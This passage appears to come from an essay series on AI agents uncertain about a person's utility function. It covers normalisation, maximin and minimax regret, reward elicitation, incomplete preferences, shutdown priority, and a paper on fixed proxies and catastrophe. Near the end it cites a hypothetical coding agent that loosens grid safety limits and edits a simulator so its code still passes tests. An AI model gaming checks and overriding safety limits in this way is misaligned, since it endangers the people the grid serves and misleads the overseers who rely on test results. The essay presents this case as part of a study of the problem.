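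An evaluator can also exploit a normalisation method by choosing her reports strategically. An earlier post in the same series considers methods that never choose an option if every candidate function prefers another option to it. Any such method is vulnerable to lying unless a single function decides everything. For example, a guest who knows that the host equalises ranges can claim to be indifferent to everything except the dish she wants to avoid.

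### When some candidates have higher stakes

Equal influence is a reasonable aim if there is no fact about how the utility functions compare. There often is such a fact when the functions describe one guest's possible needs. For the guest with a 1% chance of a peanut allergy, the peanut curry was worth −1,000 if she was allergic and 10 on average otherwise, while the roast chicken was worth 6. If the host rescales the functions so that the gap between the two dishes is the same size in each, the curry scores higher because she is 99 times as likely not to be allergic. The host then serves it without asking about allergies.

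Measuring the spread over more dishes doesn't reliably prevent this mistake. Suppose one dish in a hundred contains peanuts, and the utilities of the others have a standard deviation of 2 whether or not she is allergic. Equalizing the variances then shrinks the gap between chicken and an allergic reaction from 1,006 to about 20, and the host still serves the curry. If only one dish in a million contains peanuts, the gap is still about 900 and the host cooks the chicken. But the severity of an allergic reaction shouldn't depend on how many recipes contain peanuts.

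Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a similar objection, that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that some theories involve higher stakes than others. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say is relevant to how the theories really compare. But they think it is clearly relevant when no real comparison exists, or when the aim is to stop an improbable theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision.

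Such a theory can also determine what the number-line agent does. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that high numbers are bad. If they would then be more than eleven million times as bad as they would otherwise be good, the agent should still stay at 0. Rescaling the functions would let it move, but would also understate the danger if the stakes were real.

Another approach is to find a difference that matters equally under every candidate. A headache is presumably about as unpleasant for a guest who likes chilli as for one who hates it, so the host could measure both her possible tastes and an allergic reaction in headaches. This keeps the real stakes, but it depends on choosing a suitable comparison. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show how much that choice can matter by comparing total utilitarianism, which judges a population by the sum of its members' wellbeing, with average utilitarianism,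 which judges it by their average. If the two theories agree on the stakes in worlds with one person, total utilitarianism dominates decisions in a world of billions, but if they agree on the stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism dominates instead.

### Maximin and minimax regret

An agent can also choose a policy without averaging over the utility functions. Under *maximin*, it chooses the policy whose worst result under any candidate function is best. Under *minimax regret*, it chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where a policy's regret under a function is how far it falls short of what an agent that knew that function was the true one could have achieved. On the number line, an agent that knew the function could get 20 under U₊ and 0 under U₋.

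| Policy | Worst total | Largest regret | Expected utility, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Always go to 5 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to 1, then follow the report | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| Go to 5, then follow the report | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Go to 10, then follow the report | −10 | 10 | 5 |

Under maximin, the agent stays at 0, because any other first move loses utility under U₋. Under minimax regret, it tests with a move to 5. An agent that first moves to a and then follows the report has a regret of 10 − a under U₊ and a under U₋, and the larger of these is smallest when a is 5. Every other policy has a higher largest regret. Always going to 5 is the best constant policy by this rule, but its largest regret is twice as high.

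With an even prior, all first moves from 1 to 10 have the same expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore use maximin or minimax regret to break the tie, with no loss on average. Maximin gives 1, the test with the smallest possible loss, and minimax regret gives 5, the first move in the policy from the forum comment that introduced the example.

Maximin makes sense if the agent has no usable probabilities and a bad result would be intolerable. It needs only the utilities, and it guarantees the highest possible minimum. But it can give up very large gains to avoid very small losses. Over 1,000 moves, an agent that tests by moving to 1 could lose 1 or gain 9,991, but under maximin it would still stay at 0.

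Maximin's choice also depends on constants that don't affect which policy has the highest expected utility. Adding 11 to U₋ leaves the evaluator's preferences the same. Staying at 0 is now worth 0 under U₊ and 11 under U₋, so its worst total is still 0. Testing with a move to 1 is worth 11 under U₊ and 10 under U₋, so its worst total is 10, and maximin now recommends the test. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to a function raises the best possible result and the policy's actual result by the same amount.

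Multiplying one utility function by a constant can change what minimax regret recommends. If we replace U₋ with kU₋, minimax regret stops recommending a test when k passes 20, whereas expected utility with an even prior stops at 11.

Minimax regret needs no prior and still limits the loss from not knowing the utility function. Its policy here is to move first to 5, which leaves the evaluator's utility at most 5 below what a fully informed agent would have achieved, whichever function she has. But an agent with a good prior loses expected utility by ignoring it. If U₊ has a probability of 0.05, this policy has an expected utility of −4, while staying at 0 has an expected utility of 0. If the probability is 0.9, this policy's expected utility is 13, while the best policy's is 17.

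Adding an option that the agent would never choose can also change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the agent could pull a lever instead of making its two moves, and the lever is worth 30 under U₊ and −100 under U₋. The agent won't pull it, because doing so has a regret of 100 under U₋. But the best possible result under U₊ is now 30, so the regret of a test under U₊ rises from 10 − a to 20 − a. The agent should now test with a = 10 instead of a = 5. The lever makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility with an even prior.

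### Asking questions to reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret to decide how much to ask about a person's goals. The utility function here is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. People find it hard to specify these numbers exactly, so the method starts with rough bounds on them. It then finds the policy whose maximum regret, over all reward functions within those bounds, is lowest. If that regret is still too high, the program asks whether a particular reward is at least a given value, tightens the bounds and recalculates.

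For example, suppose the host knows that the curry is worth between 0 and 10 to the guest, the chicken between 5 and 7, and the soup between 0 and 4. Serving the curry could be as much as 7 worse than serving the chicken, but serving the chicken could be at most 5 worse than serving the curry. Without more information, the host should therefore choose the chicken.

The host then asks whether the curry is worth at least 6. If the guest says yes, the curry is worth between 6 and 10, and serving it can fall short by at most 1. If she says no, serving the chicken can fall short by at most 1. The answer reduces the largest regret from 5 to 1, although the host still doesn't know the exact value of any dish. Asking about the soup would be useless, because the chicken is better whatever the answer.

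Planning problems have far too many policies and reward functions to check one by one. Regan and Boutilier use *constraint generation*, which works with a short list of difficult cases, each pairing a possible reward function with a rival policy. The program finds the policy whose highest regret across the listed cases is lowest. It then searches all possible cases for the one in which that policy has the most regret. If this regret is higher than the policy's highest regret on the list, the program adds the case and repeats both steps. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

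The calculations can still be very demanding. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* speeds them up by using only policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. There are usually too many of these as well, so their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* uses a smaller set and adds or removes policies as the answers come in.

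This approach suits a user who can give limits but not probabilities. However, the final policy can fail to reflect useful information. If the host were nearly certain that the curry was worth 9, the curry would have the higher expected utility even before any question, but the minimax-regret choice would still be the chicken.

### Options that the evaluator cannot rank

The evaluator may have no complete ranking for the agent to learn. Suppose the guest is torn between a fish that is good for her health and a curry she would enjoy more. If she were indifferent between them, adding slightly better bread to the curry would make her choose it. But if she cannot rank them, she may still be torn even with the better bread. Decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*.

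In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the agent. She may choose at random and later make the opposite choice, which an agent that assumes complete preferences will interpret as a mistake.

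This can affect whether the agent defers to her. Suppose she decides perfectly between options she can rank, but half of her recorded choices are between options she cannot rank, and she settles those by tossing a coin. An agent that assumes her ranking is complete may conclude that she is wrong on half of those choices and on 25% of all her choices. The earlier action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At an error rate of 25%, the agent values deferring to her at 6.5 and acting without her at 8, so it acts. Deferring would have been worth 9, because she would have judged this action perfectly.

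A set of utility functions can represent an evaluator's incomplete preferences. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This differs from uncertainty about which function is true, because all the functions in the set are hers. If the number-line evaluator held both U₊ and U₋ in this sense, she could not rank any two paths with different totals. Her reports could not identify the right function, and the agent's expected gain of 5 from testing would be meaningless.

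Eckersley makes the same distinction in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Systems that let people say they are unsure usually treat that answer as indifference or missing information, but Eckersley argues that people are sometimes torn between objectives they cannot trade off. Learning from people's choices does not remove this conflict if the result must still be a complete ranking.

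Suppose the guest has strong reasons to rank curry above fish, fish above chicken, and chicken above curry. Leaving only the last comparison undecided doesn't help, because the first two still imply that curry is better than chicken. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must be undecided. The agent could then do nothing, ask for guidance, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

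*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also considers preferences that no common numerical scale can represent. If obeying a shutdown instruction has a finite value, a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. The paper therefore gives the instruction *lexical priority*. The agent first compares options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

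This rule settles conflicts between shutdown and the task, but it can make the agent extremely cautious. Suppose the agent's first priority is to minimise the probability of disobeying. If one plan's probability of disobedience is one in a billion higher than another's, the agent will reject it, however much better it does the task. The improbable theory with enormous stakes caused a similar problem, but here the priority is infinite, so reducing the probability doesn't help unless it falls to zero.

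### Optimising a fixed proxy

An agent can avoid all these comparisons by adopting one utility function and never revising it. On the number line, an agent that had settled on U₊ would go to 10 on every move, whatever the evaluator reported. If U₋ were true, the evaluator would lose 10 per move. With an agent that tested with 5, she would lose 5 in total, however many moves followed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) studies this problem for a very capable agent. The designer's true reward function r\* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises a fixed proxy r̂. The agent knows exactly how its policies affect the world, but its only information about the designer's goals is the proxy.

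The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between two baselines. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected result from a policy chosen without information about the environment or r\*. For example, a robot that moved at random would probably fall over and do little harm. The *primordial value* is the best expected result of competently maximising a reward function that contains no information about r\*. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something of no use to anyone.

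One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could correct this fault, but the paper argues that there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance.

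The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about r\* a safe proxy must contain. If the agent's expected performance is at least V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/α) × [V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))]

bits. Here ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result it averages. To find α, take the chance that an agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The highest such chance for any outcome is α. If α is small, the designer has to describe many good outcomes, because the agent may be unable to reach most of them.

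Suppose V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and α is one in a million. The bracket is then about 4, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. With the same V† and α, the bound reaches a terabyte only if ε is about 2^(−16,000,000). The paper informally estimates that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem itself does not show that real systems need so much information.

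The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives the agent no information about similar ones. Human preferences are rarely independent in this way. Someone who wants the lights on today probably wants them on tomorrow. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. The paper argues that the bound would still be very large, but this assumes that in any given environment the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If some could be attainable when others were not, the agent would have a better chance of reaching at least one outcome in the group than of reaching any particular one, and the bound would be lower.

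The paper also proves that even a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. The agent starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and the designer penalises it for moving too far from this starting point. If some of these policies may really be better than others, then for any positive number of bits, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than V₀. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a suitable combination exists but not how to find it.

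In the paper's model, uninformed policies do fairly well because the environment is already related to what the designer wants. A fixed proxy cannot reflect what the agent later learns from the environment. An agent that stayed uncertain about r\* and had a correct prior could update on this evidence as well as on the designer's instructions, then maximise the expected true reward. It could always choose the best uninformed policy, so on average it would do no worse than V₀. As with rewards, this no longer holds if the agent misreads the evidence.

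The paper suggests letting the agent keep learning about the designer's preferences as it acts. The designer could give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorems do not cover this case, and the paper leaves open when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
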